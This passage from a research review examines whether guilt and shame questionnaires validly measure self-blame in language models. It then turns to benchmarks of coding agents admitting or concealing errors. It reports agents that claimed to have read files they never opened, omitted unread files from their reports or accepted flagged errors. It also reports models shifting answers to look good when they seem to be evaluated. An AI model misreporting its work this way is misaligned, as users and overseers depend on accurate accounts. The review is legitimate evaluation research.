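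| Model and mode | One item at a time | Whole form at once |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 72 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 1 | 49 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 47 | 1 |
| Grok 4 Fast Beta | 1 | 12 |
| ChatGPT, extended thinking | 3 | 1 |
| ChatGPT, standard | 1 | 1 |

Claude declined the role of client. It said it lacked feelings, and it would not treat the questionnaires as descriptions of its inner experience.

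Gemini Fast's score rose by 48 points when it received the whole form, while Grok Expert's fell by 46. Khadangi and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Grok often identified a questionnaire when given all of it and then gave healthy answers. That could explain Grok Expert's drop, but not Gemini Fast's rise. Each cell also contains only one score, so the effect of the format can't be separated from chance.

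Gemini Pro scored 72, the maximum, which means it gave the top rating to all 24 items. A respondent who always picks the highest number would get the same score. The inventory divides its points between a guilt part and a shame part, and at the maximum each part gets exactly half, so the score doesn't show whether the model leans towards guilt or shame.

This inventory also differs from a proneness scale such as the GASP. People rate how much shame they feel as a result of a traumatic experience, which may be something another person did to them. On the GASP, they rate how they would react to a future misdeed of their own. A survivor of an assault could score high on the inventory and low on the GASP. A model has no trauma to report except what it has just made up in the conversation. Gemini, for instance, had described safety testers' attempts to trick it as "gaslighting on an industrial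 scale". Its shame score may mostly measure how faithfully it continued that story.

The open answers are closer to the subject of self-blame. ChatGPT's answers about its own mistakes described shame ("I misled someone") but also an urge to defend itself, on the grounds that it had done what it could within its limits. By the usual definitions, "I misled someone" expresses guilt rather than shame, because it judges an act, and the defence resembles externalisation. A questionnaire that used the words "guilt" and "shame" without describing a reaction would have recorded the label "shame" and missed both the guilt and the defence.

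The clearest result about framing comes from a separate experiment with the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. For people, a score of 10 or more falls in the moderate or severe range. Khadangi and colleagues ran 100 sessions, 25 in each of four interview styles, across five versions of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini.

- With a warm, supportive therapist, 80% of sessions reached that range, and the average score was 13.1.
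- With a cognitive therapist, who asked for a more balanced restatement after every answer, 96% did, and the average was 14.0.
- In a neutral structured interview, none did, and the average was 0.04.
- When the interviewer told the model to say so if it would be misleading to claim feelings, none did, and every numerical score was 0.

The zeros in the last condition are unsurprising, because the interviewer had practically invited the models to deny having feelings. The neutral interview is more revealing because the models' anxiety disappeared there too without that invitation, although the interviewer did ask them to avoid language of emotional reassurance. These results come from an anxiety scale, but the same could happen to guilt-proneness scores. If a warm therapist moves a model from one end of a scale to the other, its score under a single framing can't be treated as a fixed property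 of the model.

Khadangi and colleagues emphasise that the models kept writing about training, evaluation and constraint, even when every question came in a fresh conversation. Language about shame or punishment appeared in 42% of answers in ordinary therapy sessions and in 44% when the researchers banned words such as "training" and "developers". This language disappeared when they told the models to write about themselves in the third person and without emotion. The themes were therefore stable across many changes, but the emotional language, which guilt and shame scales rely on, varied with the instructions.

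### Recognising the test

At the end of all 100 anxiety sessions, the models could name the GAD-7. Because scores still ranged from 0 to the severe range, recognition doesn't by itself produce healthy answers. (The researchers asked about recognition only after the last item, so a model might have worked out the name at that point.)

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, measured familiarity with four well-known questionnaires on personality, values, morality and antisocial traits. The GASP was not among them. They tested 21 models in several ways:

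- The models matched items to the traits they measure almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.94 out of 1. Guessing would give about 0.2 on the personality questionnaire.
- They filled in a missing key word correctly for 39% of items on average, and GPT-5 did so for 79%.
- When the researchers asked for a particular score on an item, GPT-5 missed it by only 0.1 points on average. Random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73.

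The near-perfect matching is weak evidence of memorisation, because any careful reader can tell that an item about being talkative concerns extraversion. When models tried to reproduce items from the questionnaire's name and the item number, their text was on average no closer to the original than a short definition of the trait would be. The last result, that models can hit a target score, is more troubling for a self-blame scale, because a model that can hit any target can also produce the score of a decent, guilt-prone person. It doesn't need to have memorised the GASP to do this, since the items make the decent answer fairly obvious. Rewording the items therefore helps against memorised answers but not against a model that understands the purpose of the question.

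### Looking good

Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* cites earlier work in which GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 shifted towards desirable traits when they inferred that someone was evaluating them, with larger shifts in newer models. Ordinary personality scores also show this pattern. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 2.11 out of 5 on neuroticism and 4.27 on agreeableness, compared with 3.04 and 3.66 for people.

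In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) assigned 50 invented personalities to each of nine models. For each personality, they asked the model to fill in a questionnaire on five personality traits twice, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. When the models rated each statement separately, the instruction to make a good impression moved scores significantly in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait.

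The researchers then paired statements that were almost equally desirable and asked the models which one described the persona better. Only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. The paired choices recovered the assigned personalities somewhat less accurately than the separate ratings, but in most cases their scores still correlated at least 0.5 with the assigned personalities. Because the models had been told to look good, the experiment shows how easily ratings can be distorted, but not how much models distort them without that instruction.

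Okada and colleagues' remedy would suit a self-blame scale, but the GASP's reactions don't work well with it. "Think more carefully next time" is much more respectable than "quit", so nearly every model would choose it. A useful pair needs two reactions that both sound responsible. For the broken leap-year test, these might be "tell the user about the failure straight away" and "fix the test first, so as not to waste the user's time". A model that chooses the second might be more likely to leave an error unmentioned, though that choice isn't obviously less decent.

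### How agreement can look like a link between guilt and shame

People tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which is called *acquiescence* or agreement bias. Models may have the opposite bias. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models differently worded questions about legal texts. Changing a neutral choice such as "valid or void" into an English yes-or-no question increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. Four of the five models also answered "no" more often when asked whether they *disagreed*, even though "no" then meant agreement. The bias seemed to be towards the word "no" rather than towards disagreement. Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

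Other models favour "yes". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports strong biases in both directions, depending on the model, and Vasiliuk and colleagues excluded Falcon-7B Instruct because it answered "true" to 96% of statements. None of these studies used a seven-point likelihood scale, where the equivalent bias would be a preference for high or low numbers.

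The GASP offers no protection against such a habit. Cohen's key has no reverse-scored items, so a higher rating always means a higher score. Suppose that a model's observed guilt score $G$ and shame score $S$ each consist of a real tendency, $g$ or $s$, plus the same preference for high numbers, $b$:

$$G = g + b, \qquad S = s + b$$

If $g$, $s$ and $b$ are unrelated across models, the two scores share only $b$, and their correlation is

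$$r = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sqrt{(\sigma_g^2+\sigma_b^2)(\sigma_s^2+\sigma_b^2)}}$$

When all three variances are equal, this gives $r = 1/2$. The same correlation appears in an invented set of eight models, one for each combination of real guilt (3 or 5), real shame (3 or 5) and bias (+1 or −1). Real guilt and real shame are unrelated in this set, but the observed scores correlate at 0.5. A researcher might conclude that guilt and shame go together in language models, when the correlation comes only from differences in how far the models' answers lean toward high numbers. If all eight had the same bias, it would raise or lower every average without creating any correlation.

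Social desirability should also raise guilt ratings and lower withdrawal ratings. It may raise negative self-evaluation too, since feeling bad about oneself after a misdeed can look like a sign of conscience. If a desirability bias with the same variance as the others is added to the guilt and self-evaluation scores and subtracted from the withdrawal score, guilt and self-evaluation will correlate 0.67, while neither will correlate with withdrawal because the two biases cancel out. This roughly matches the pattern in Curtis's students, whose negative self-evaluation went with guilt much more than with withdrawal. This doesn't show that the students' answers were biased, but the same pattern in models would be poor evidence that they have separate tendencies towards guilt and withdrawal.

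Reversed items remove a constant preference for high numbers. A researcher could pair "you would think more carefully before speaking" with "you would go on speaking just as before" and subtract the second rating from 8. A model with a real tendency of 5 and a bias of +1 rates the first item 6 and the second 4 (the 3 it should give, plus 1). The second rating becomes 4 after reversal, and the average of 6 and 4 is 5, the real value. This method works less well for a model that misreads negations, and it doesn't correct for social desirability bias, because a model can easily identify the socially desirable item.

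### Scales that catch bad answers

Some clinical questionnaires include checks of this kind. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI-2) has 567 true-or-false statements, and some of its scales measure the quality of the answers rather than the person. One scale detects respondents who answer "true" to statements that contradict each other. Another counts inconsistent answers to pairs of related statements. Others detect defensiveness or implausible virtue.

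Vasiliuk and colleagues adapted the test to models. The "true" scale flagged Falcon-7B Instruct. Among the other models, the items within each scale mostly agreed about as well as they do in people, with alphas around 0.8, but not in models with very high inconsistency scores. The checks identified models whose answers nobody should interpret. A researcher could add similar checks to a self-blame scale by including reversed items and pairs of near-duplicates, and decide in advance which scores would disqualify a model.

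These checks would miss the most likely problem with a modern assistant, which is that it always gives the answer a conscientious person would give. Such a model will pass because its answers to duplicate and reversed items will be consistent. Defensiveness scales are designed to catch people who claim too much virtue, but they assume that few honest people would claim it. That assumption may not hold for an assistant, which might be right when it says it never loses its temper with users.

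### From early confidence to mixed results

The most optimistic evidence on stability comes from an older study, from 2023, in which Huang, Jiao and colleagues gave each model 2,500 versions of a personality questionnaire. The versions combined five instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five ways of labelling the options and two orders of options. The standard deviation of GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores was 0.3 to 0.4 on the five traits, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 among people, and the scores did not change significantly over several months. The researchers concluded that the questionnaire was satisfactorily reliable for this model.

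Only 77 of the 2,500 results were outliers, and nearly all of them came from Arabic or Chinese versions that labelled the options with numerals in descending order, so that 1 meant strong agreement. The model probably mixed up the two ends of the scale. A GASP study can test for this by running half the sessions with 1 as "very likely".

The comparison with people offers limited reassurance, because the human figures describe differences between many people, while the model's figures describe variation in one respondent's answers. A useful scale needs that variation to be small compared with the differences between models. In the 20 repetitions reported in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, agreeableness averaged 4.24 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 4.27 for GPT-4o and 4.27 for GPT-5, with standard deviations of 0.13 to 0.32. Those scores are fairly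 steady but barely distinguish the three models. Conscientiousness differed more, at 4.69 for GPT-5 and about 4.1 for the other two. If guilt-proneness scores are as similar across models as agreeableness scores, because all developers want a contrite assistant, then even a reliable scale could not predict which models admit their errors more honestly.

Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023), in *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, objected that earlier studies had shown small variations without calculating how well answers from two occasions agreed. When they tested seven models, agreement varied by model, questionnaire and trait. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that results varied greatly when measurements were repeated and when the same items were reworded.

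Recent results suggest that scores hardly move when nothing changes between runs, but can shift when the conversation or prompt does. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in a clinical questionnaire 50 times, and in 30% of cases an item got exactly the same rating every time. But the scores of four out of five models rose during a neutral conversation of nine exchanges. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found that personality scores were stable under neutral conditions and shifted when the prompt mentioned a location or an event. The shifts were much larger in AutoGen, a system in which models work as agents. Its conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points for several of the locations.

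Self-reported scores don't always drift during a conversation. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models that played assigned characters changed their scores by no more than 0.2 points between the sixth and eighteenth turns. Over the same turns, however, observers' ratings of how the most intense characters behaved in conversation fell by about 3 to 4 points.

Running the same prompt fifty times measures little more than the randomness of sampling. A convincing test of whether a coding agent's answers are stable would vary the questionnaire's wording, format and order of options. It would also give the questionnaire at the start of a session and again after an hour of debugging, when the agent has errors to report.

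### Reading blame from free text

A researcher can avoid asking a model for ratings by having it explain what went wrong and classifying the explanation. Psychologists have long classified explanations in people's speech and writing. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two methods. In the older Attributional Style Questionnaire, respondents name a cause and rate it themselves. In the second method, trained readers rate explanations that people have already given. This works on archived text from people who never took a test, but the manual rating is slow.

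To automate it, Zhou and colleagues built a collection of 42,000 life events, each with an explanation and a label such as internal, external, global or specific. A language model wrote the explanations, and people reviewed the doubtful ones. In a sample of 1,000, the labels matched the consensus of three experts 91.1% of the time. Small classifiers trained on the collection were more accurate on average than the larger language models given only instructions or a few examples.

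A researcher could rate coding agents' accounts of a broken test in the same way. The agent wouldn't have to imagine a mishap, there would be no psychological test for it to recognise, and its answer would come from the setting the researcher cares about. But Zhou and colleagues didn't test their classifiers on models' explanations of their own errors, and a classifier trained on accounts of pay raises and car accidents might misread a bug report.

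The classifier would also need the logs, because an external explanation counts as externalisation only if the error was the agent's own, and sometimes the test runner is unreliable. An agent that doesn't mention the failed test gives the classifier nothing to rate, so the worst concealment would be missing from the data unless the researcher asked every agent about the failure. But after asking, the researcher can't tell whether the agent would have volunteered it. The researcher could use separate tasks, pointing out the failure in some and rating the explanation, and in others saying nothing and checking whether the agent reports it.

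## Whether guilt and shame scores mean the same thing in a model as in a person

A model could give the same answers to a guilt questionnaire every week even if they had nothing to do with guilt. Psychologists face a milder version of this problem when they give a questionnaire to people in a new country or age group. They usually identify which answers rise and fall together in the group the test was designed for, then check whether the same pattern appears in the new group.

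### Factors, loadings and intercepts

*Factor analysis* starts from the correlations between items. If people who rate one guilt item highly also tend to rate the other guilt items highly, a single underlying trait, or *factor*, may be behind all of those answers. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write the relation between one trait and one item as

$$X_i = a_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

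Here $X_i$ is the score on item $i$, $\xi$ is the respondent's level of the trait and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The intercept $a_i$ is the expected score at a trait level of zero. The loading $\lambda_i$ is how many points the expected score rises when the trait rises by one.

The equation can be tested against data. If the items and the trait all have a variance of 1, the correlation between two items should equal the product of their loadings. Three items with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 should therefore correlate at 0.56 (first and second), 0.40 (first and third) and 0.35 (second and third). If the second and third items actually correlate at −0.10, one factor can't explain all three items. In *exploratory* factor analysis, the researcher uses the data to estimate how many factors there are and which items belong to each. In *confirmatory* factor analysis, the researcher specifies the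 factors in advance and measures how closely the predicted correlations match the observed ones.

*Measurement invariance* means that two respondents with the same level of the trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Researchers usually test it in steps of increasing strictness:

1. **Same factors.** The same items go together in both groups.
2. **Same loadings.** A one-point rise in the trait moves each item by the same amount in both groups. Researchers can then compare how strongly the trait is related to something else, such as confessing.
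3. **Same intercepts.** Respondents with equal trait levels get equal expected scores. Only then does a difference between the groups' average scores show a difference in the trait.

The invented example below shows how equal scores can mislead. Each respondent rates one guilt item from 1 to 7, and guilt-proneness ranges from 0 to 6.

| Respondent | Intercept | Loading | Guilt-proneness | Expected rating |
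|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 1.0 | 3 | 4 |
| Model A | 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Model B | 4 | 0 | any level | 4 |

Suppose a person and two models all answer 4 on the same guilt item. Model A is twice as guilt-prone as the person. Model B would answer 4 however guilt-prone it was, because something else determines its answer. Comparing the ratings alone could not distinguish these three cases.

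Sühr and colleagues therefore object to studies that call a model's personality human-like because its average scores resemble people's. Human averages on a common five-point personality questionnaire lie between 2.89 and 3.66, so a respondent with a crude habit of answering can easily score in that range. If the model's average is different, the researcher can always say that it has a different personality. Such a study could hardly provide evidence against the idea that models have personalities. A test of invariance can, because it shows whether the trait explains the model's answers as well as it explains people's, although it can't prove that a model lacks the trait.

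A scale doesn't need to work the same way in people and models to be useful. If some odd combination of GASP answers predicted which coding agents report the broken leap-year test, a developer could use it without knowing what it measured, as long as the items worked the same way across those agents. But without invariance between people and models, the finding that guilt-prone people make fewer unethical decisions is no reason to expect the same of a model with a high guilt score.

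### Which respondents should differ

Guilt-proneness describes differences between people, and factor analysis requires respondents who differ. Researchers studying language models have to decide what counts as a respondent, and their choice affects the factors they find.

| What varies | What the factors may reflect |
|---|---|
| Repeated answers from one model | Chance in the choice of words |
| Prompts and formats | Sensitivity to wording |
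| Characters the model plays | What it has learned about how traits go together in people |
| Models | Differences in how developers built and trained them |

A correlation found by comparing different individuals may not hold for one individual at different moments, and vice versa. Fast typists often make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but any one typist makes more mistakes when hurrying.

*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) has a model play 272 different people. It puts each person's answers to one questionnaire in the system prompt and asks the model to fill in six other questionnaires as that person. The resulting correlations between 16 subscales can then be compared with the correlations in the people's own answers. A close match would show that the model has learned, for example, that anxious people tend to report certain other feelings, but not that the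 model is anxious or that its own answers follow the same pattern when it isn't playing anyone.

Even models that imitate people don't always pass a test of invariance. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares item loadings on the 44-item Big Five Inventory between people and models that imitate them. In one version of the imitations, the loadings of five of the eight neuroticism items differed significantly from those in people, by about 0.10 to 0.20. Differences of that size would distort comparisons between people and models but would not make them worthless.

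The natural way to test whether guilt-proneness predicts honesty about errors is to compare the models a user might choose between, each with the system prompt it would have in use. But there are few of these models and many are related, so a study can't sample several hundred independently trained ones, as it easily could with people.

### Human factors that did not appear

In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) compared answers from 365 British adults with about 400 sets of answers from each of three OpenAI models that have since been replaced (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo). To make the models' answers vary, they drew the temperature at random between 0 and 1. The people and the models all answered the HEXACO-60, which measures six personality traits with ten items each, and a 42-item scale of dark traits such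 as sadistic cruelty.

The researchers first ran a confirmatory analysis of the HEXACO-60. The people's answers fitted the intended factors only moderately, with a comparative fit index of 0.75 (the maximum is 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.90). The analysis of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave correlations between factors greater than 1, which is impossible, and the analysis of GPT-4 never reached a solution. GPT-4 Turbo gave exactly the same answer to some items every time, so the researchers couldn't analyse it at all. On the dark-traits scale, the answers to different items had too little in common for a factor analysis of either GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4.

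In people, an exploratory analysis then found factors close to the intended traits, plus one extra. In both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the largest factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, where agreement counts against the trait. The models' answers evidently depended more on whether an item was worded for or against the trait than on its subject. Repeating the analysis at ten fixed temperatures produced no sensible factors either.

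Total scores would have hidden this failure in GPT-4. People who scored higher on honesty and humility scored lower on all four dark traits, with correlations from −0.33 to −0.57. GPT-3.5 Turbo's correlations were about +0.4, but GPT-4's were −0.22 to −0.24, so a researcher who looked only at GPT-4's totals might have declared the questionnaires valid for it. Researchers could make the same mistake with a guilt scale, because a negative correlation between guilt scores and intentions to cheat would look like validation even if the guilt items had no common factor.

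The weak point is that Peereboom and colleagues treated one model as a population, though they acknowledge that it may be more like an individual. Four hundred answers from one person on one afternoon might not show the six HEXACO factors either, because that person's traits would hardly change. The researchers reply that even an individual's totals should correlate in the expected directions, but the typing example suggests that they needn't. The results show that the HEXACO-60 can't be used to interpret random differences between one model's answers, but they are weaker evidence about differences between models.

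*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which three models answered another personality questionnaire, the BFI-2, and its items did not form their usual five groups. The fit of the five-group structure was far below acceptable levels, even where Cronbach's alpha looked good. A high alpha on the GASP's four guilt items would therefore be poor evidence that they measure one trait in models.

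*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) takes the opposite view and calls such analyses "both trivial and irrelevant" as measures of what models can do. It argues that questionnaires often fail tests of fit and invariance even between human cultures, so nobody should expect a model to pass. The mediocre fit among Peereboom and colleagues' human respondents supports this, but those people's answers still formed recognisable traits, unlike the models'. The objection also concerns how realistically models can imitate personalities, which is a different question from how to interpret a model's own guilt score. Interpreting that score requires knowing what the model's answers depend on, even if questionnaires rarely pass these tests among people.

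### One dimension across 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, compared models with each other, which is closer to what a study of error admission would need. They gave 50 models from 16 developers 45 questionnaires on personality, emotion, values, well-being and other subjects. They sent each item in a separate request, without assigning the model a persona. They then reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and looked for the weighted combination of the 45 scores that varied most between models.

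That single combination accounted for 47.1% of the variation, and the next two accounted for 12.0% and 6.8%. Of the 45 scores, 32 had a correlation stronger than 0.5 with the first combination, including scores from questionnaires on empathy, mindfulness, personality and the need for definite answers. Much of a model's profile on these questionnaires therefore repeats the same finding about its character, though it may look like dozens of separate findings.

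Plisiecki and colleagues call it the *Pinocchio dimension*, because models at one end more readily say they have feelings, bodily sensations and an inner life. Two kinds of evidence support this reading. When the researchers told the models to answer as a typical human would, the models disagreed less, especially on items about inner experience, such as mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. A score based on the items where disagreement shrank correlated 0.86 with the main dimension. Three psychology students also rated the content of 300 items without seeing any model's answers. Items that described inner life tended to fall toward the "Pinocchio" end, and socially desirable items were linked even more strongly to the opposite end. But the six properties the students rated together explained only 22% of the differences between items.

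The 47.1% figure describes variation in summary scores, one per questionnaire. The researchers built each score from the questionnaire's leading factor or component, which leaves out its other dimensions. The share of variation in all the individual answers may be quite different. People did not fill in the same 45 questionnaires for comparison, so the figure is evidence about how models differ from one another, not a test of invariance between models and people.

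None of the 45 was a dedicated guilt or shame scale, but the GASP seems likely to have the same problem. A model that refuses to claim feelings might rate the judgement items low and the repair items high. Those scores would suggest that a person makes amends without remorse, but in the model they might reflect only a policy of not claiming feelings. Developers don't seem to apply such a policy uniformly, since GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 on the Pinocchio dimension and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.3, the lowest of all. A researcher could give models the GASP alongside unrelated questions about inner life, and check whether guilt scores still differ between models that claim inner life to the same degree.

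### Thunder and lightning

A guilt scale and a shame scale can measure different things in models only if the models distinguish guilt from shame. The results of two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether they do.

In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked 871 Americans and six models what the offender would feel, and how strongly, in 450 everyday breaches of social norms, such as wearing a friend's underwear. Each person judged three scenarios, and at least three people judged each one. Guilt made up about 22% of the emotions people attributed to offenders, and shame about 19%. The three commercial models gave roughly similar figures (19–27% for guilt and 13–17% for shame), while the three open models gave higher ones (28–32% and 24–28%). After correlating the strengths of the emotions, the researchers concluded that models "over-associate guilt with shame",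 meaning that the models' ratings of the two emotions rose and fell together more closely than people's did.

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) instead examined what guilt and shame are like. It used 270 short scenarios covering 15 emotions, including 18 each for guilt and shame. The prompts named the emotion, as in "Imagine that you recently [situation] and you felt guilt". Eight models and 41 people then rated the situations on 17 scales, such as how pleasant the situation was, how responsible they were for it and how much effort it required. A simple classifier predicted the emotion from these ratings.

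The classifier did much better with the models' ratings than with people's. Its average score across the 15 emotions, where 1 is perfect, was 0.63 to 0.80 for models and 0.26 for people. It misclassified 47% of shame scenarios as guilt when using people's ratings, compared with 23% for models. Some of this gap comes from the people's noisier ratings, but when the researchers added matching noise to the models' ratings, the classifier still scored 0.52 to 0.69 on them.

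The advantage is less impressive for guilt and shame. A second classifier that had to choose only between those two was right 55% of the time with people's ratings, barely better than guessing, and 56% to 85% of the time with models' ratings. Its average over all pairs of emotions was 94% to 97%, depending on the model, so guilt and shame were unusually hard to separate even in models. The 17 scales may be part of the reason. One covers whether the respondent could influence the situation, but none covers whether they condemned the act or their whole self, or whether anybody else found out, which are the differences that theories of guilt and shame emphasise.

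The two results don't conflict, because Rai and colleagues measured how often guilt and shame come together, while *Too Categorical to be Human* measured how different they are. A model can describe guilt and shame quite differently and still expect an offender to feel both.

The comparison in *Beyond Right and Wrong* has a further problem, because its correlations for people use every individual's rating of every scenario, while those for models use one set of ratings per scenario. Individual ratings contain more noise, which weakens correlations. If guilt and shame really correlated 0.8 across scenarios and half the variance in each person's ratings was unrelated noise, the observed correlation would be 0.4. People would then seem to separate guilt from shame more than they really do. (Raters who expect strong emotions everywhere would push the correlation the other way.) But noise alone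 can't explain the whole pattern, because it should also have made the link between shame and embarrassment look weaker in people than in models, and Rai and colleagues found the opposite. Models probably do group these emotions somewhat differently than people do, but the size of the difference will be uncertain until someone computes both sets of correlations in the same way.

Neither study tested whether *respondents* with higher guilt scores also have higher shame scores, which is what matters for the GASP. Both used questions about human emotions in particular scenarios, and a model could answer those perfectly without having a self-blame style of its own. To test how guilt and shame scores are related, a study would need to give many models guilt and shame items about their own errors and check whether the two sets of items form separate factors across those models.

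### Whether shame needs a past

Some philosophers would say that no factor analysis could show whether shame scores mean the same thing in a model as in a person. *Functional Emotion Without Character* argues that shame needs a self with its own history, a character that has been exposed, and a reputation it could still lose. A man caught stealing office supplies has to face his colleagues afterwards, but an assistant that writes "I am not fit to work on this code" may begin its next conversation with no record of the failure.

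Giving the assistant a memory doesn't necessarily remove the objection. Many agents can now read logs of their earlier sessions, but *Functional Emotion Without Character* distinguishes looking up an event from having been changed by it. A person who reads in an old diary that they betrayed a friend may feel ashamed because the event is part of how they see themselves. An agent might read "broke the leap-year test on Tuesday" in its log the same way it reads the project's documentation.

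Functionalists reply that a disposition can be defined by what triggers it and what it causes. Suppose that agents condemn their own abilities, give up tasks they could finish and hide their next mistake after a mistake is exposed in front of the user, but do none of this when the mistake stays private. That pattern resembles shame-proneness in ways that matter to the user, and a researcher can measure it without deciding whether an agent has a self. *Functional Emotion Without Character* accepts much of this reasoning, and allows that states described only in text could play the role of an emotion if they constrained what the agent did next as firmly as a flat battery constrains a robot. But it argues that a sentence about being ashamed usually doesn't constrain an agent that firmly, because the agent can ignore the sentence, contradict it a moment later or lose it when someone changes the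 prompt.

The functionalist's argument is stronger for predicting behaviour, but the objection still limits what a shame scale can measure. Many of shame's effects in people come later, such as avoiding a colleague for weeks or leaving a job. If an assistant has no counterpart to those effects, it can't have the whole disposition that the GASP's withdrawal items describe. Its answers to those items may then depend on something else, and their loadings in the equation could be near zero. Guilt over a specific act requires less of an assistant, because the act, the damage and the chance to report it can all occur within one conversation.

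But guilt does require the agent to treat the error as its own. *Functional Emotion Without Character* proposes asking whether a system distinguishes events it caused from events it merely read about, and a researcher could test this with the broken leap-year test. The log would show that the agent's own edit broke the test in half the runs, and that another agent's edit broke it in the other half. The damage and the user would be the same. If the agent blamed itself and offered repairs only for its own edit, its response would at least have the right trigger for guilt. If it reported the failure just as promptly and accurately in both cases, its reports would be honest, but the researcher would have no reason to attribute that honesty to guilt.

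## Measuring whether a model admits or conceals its errors

A fair test of whether an agent admits its errors has to meet four conditions. The agent must have made an actual error, because asking about an imaginary one only produces another questionnaire answer. Evidence of the error, such as the output of a failed test, must be in the agent's *context*, the text it can read while it writes its report. The agent must have a chance to mention the error before anyone asks about it. Finally, the researcher must be able to check the report against a record the agent can't edit, such as a log of its commands.

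Few studies meet all four criteria. Some tests hide the evidence of an error from the agent, so they count it as concealing an error it doesn't know about. Tests in which the agent is asked "did you break anything?" measure only whether it admits errors when questioned, as the agents that deleted databases did.

### Noticing an error and reporting it

An agent that doesn't mention the broken leap-year test may be hiding the failure or may not have noticed it. Only hiding it is evidence about the agent's self-blame style.

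Coding agents very often fail to notice their own errors. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents extend a software feature over several stages, each time building on their own earlier code. Hidden tests graded every stage, but the agents were not told the results. In stages that followed a failed one, the agents did not notice the earlier error 94.9% of the time. If their reports were compared only with the hidden test results, they would appear to conceal many errors, most of which they had not noticed.

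Sometimes agents see evidence of an error and decide that nothing is wrong. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine models long chains of programming work. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1's own type checker flagged 11 methods, and the agent judged them acceptable. In another, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got "not a number" where the documentation specified 0. It accepted this because the previous release's code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. Both agents had the evidence in their context but may have been sincere in their conclusions.

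After recognising a failure, a model still has to start a report and finish the admission. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied these steps in small models trained on an arithmetic puzzle. The models nearly always reached a point where they could have begun a report (the median probability was 0.95), but they differed widely in whether they then admitted failure. Inserting the paragraph break that usually preceded a report in training made admissions more frequent. Adding a message that a verifier had found the answer wrong did not make reporting more consistent. Admission in these models apparently depended more on a formatting cue than on evidence of failure. Feng and colleagues also note that they can't tell from their results whether a model that did not admit its error had recognised it.

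A researcher can reduce the uncertainty by sorting errors by the evidence the agent received. If an agent ran the leap-year test, got a failing result and didn't report it, it may have concealed the error. If it never ran the test, it failed to check its work, which is a different fault.

### Files that agents said they had read

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review collections of files and checked whether the agents admitted to leaving some unread. The evidence of this error is always in the agent's context, because its own commands and their results show which files it opened.

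Their test suite, OverclaimBench, has five jobs:

- auditing the security of a billing service
- reviewing an infrastructure configuration
- deciding whether a payments service is ready for release
- vetting 240 files of mathematical proofs
- planning a software team's next two weeks or so of work from 519 documents

All the jobs were feasible, and the files fit within the commercial models' context limits. The prompts didn't encourage cheating. They asked the agents to describe the scope of their review, which gave the agents an obvious place to mention unread files without being asked about them directly.

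Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the reports from those runs into three categories:

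- An *admission* discloses that the review was incomplete. In one, Claude Opus 5 said it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called the unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".
- An *omission* doesn't disclose the gap but makes no explicit claim to have read everything. GPT-5.6-terra opened 136 of 221 code files and wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but it gave the impression that the agent had read them.
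- An *explicit overclaim* says that the agent read files it never opened. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported reading all of them in full.

Smyth and colleagues call both omissions and explicit overclaims misleading. Together they made up 80.4% of the incomplete runs.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Admission | Omission | Explicit overclaim | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
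| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 24% |
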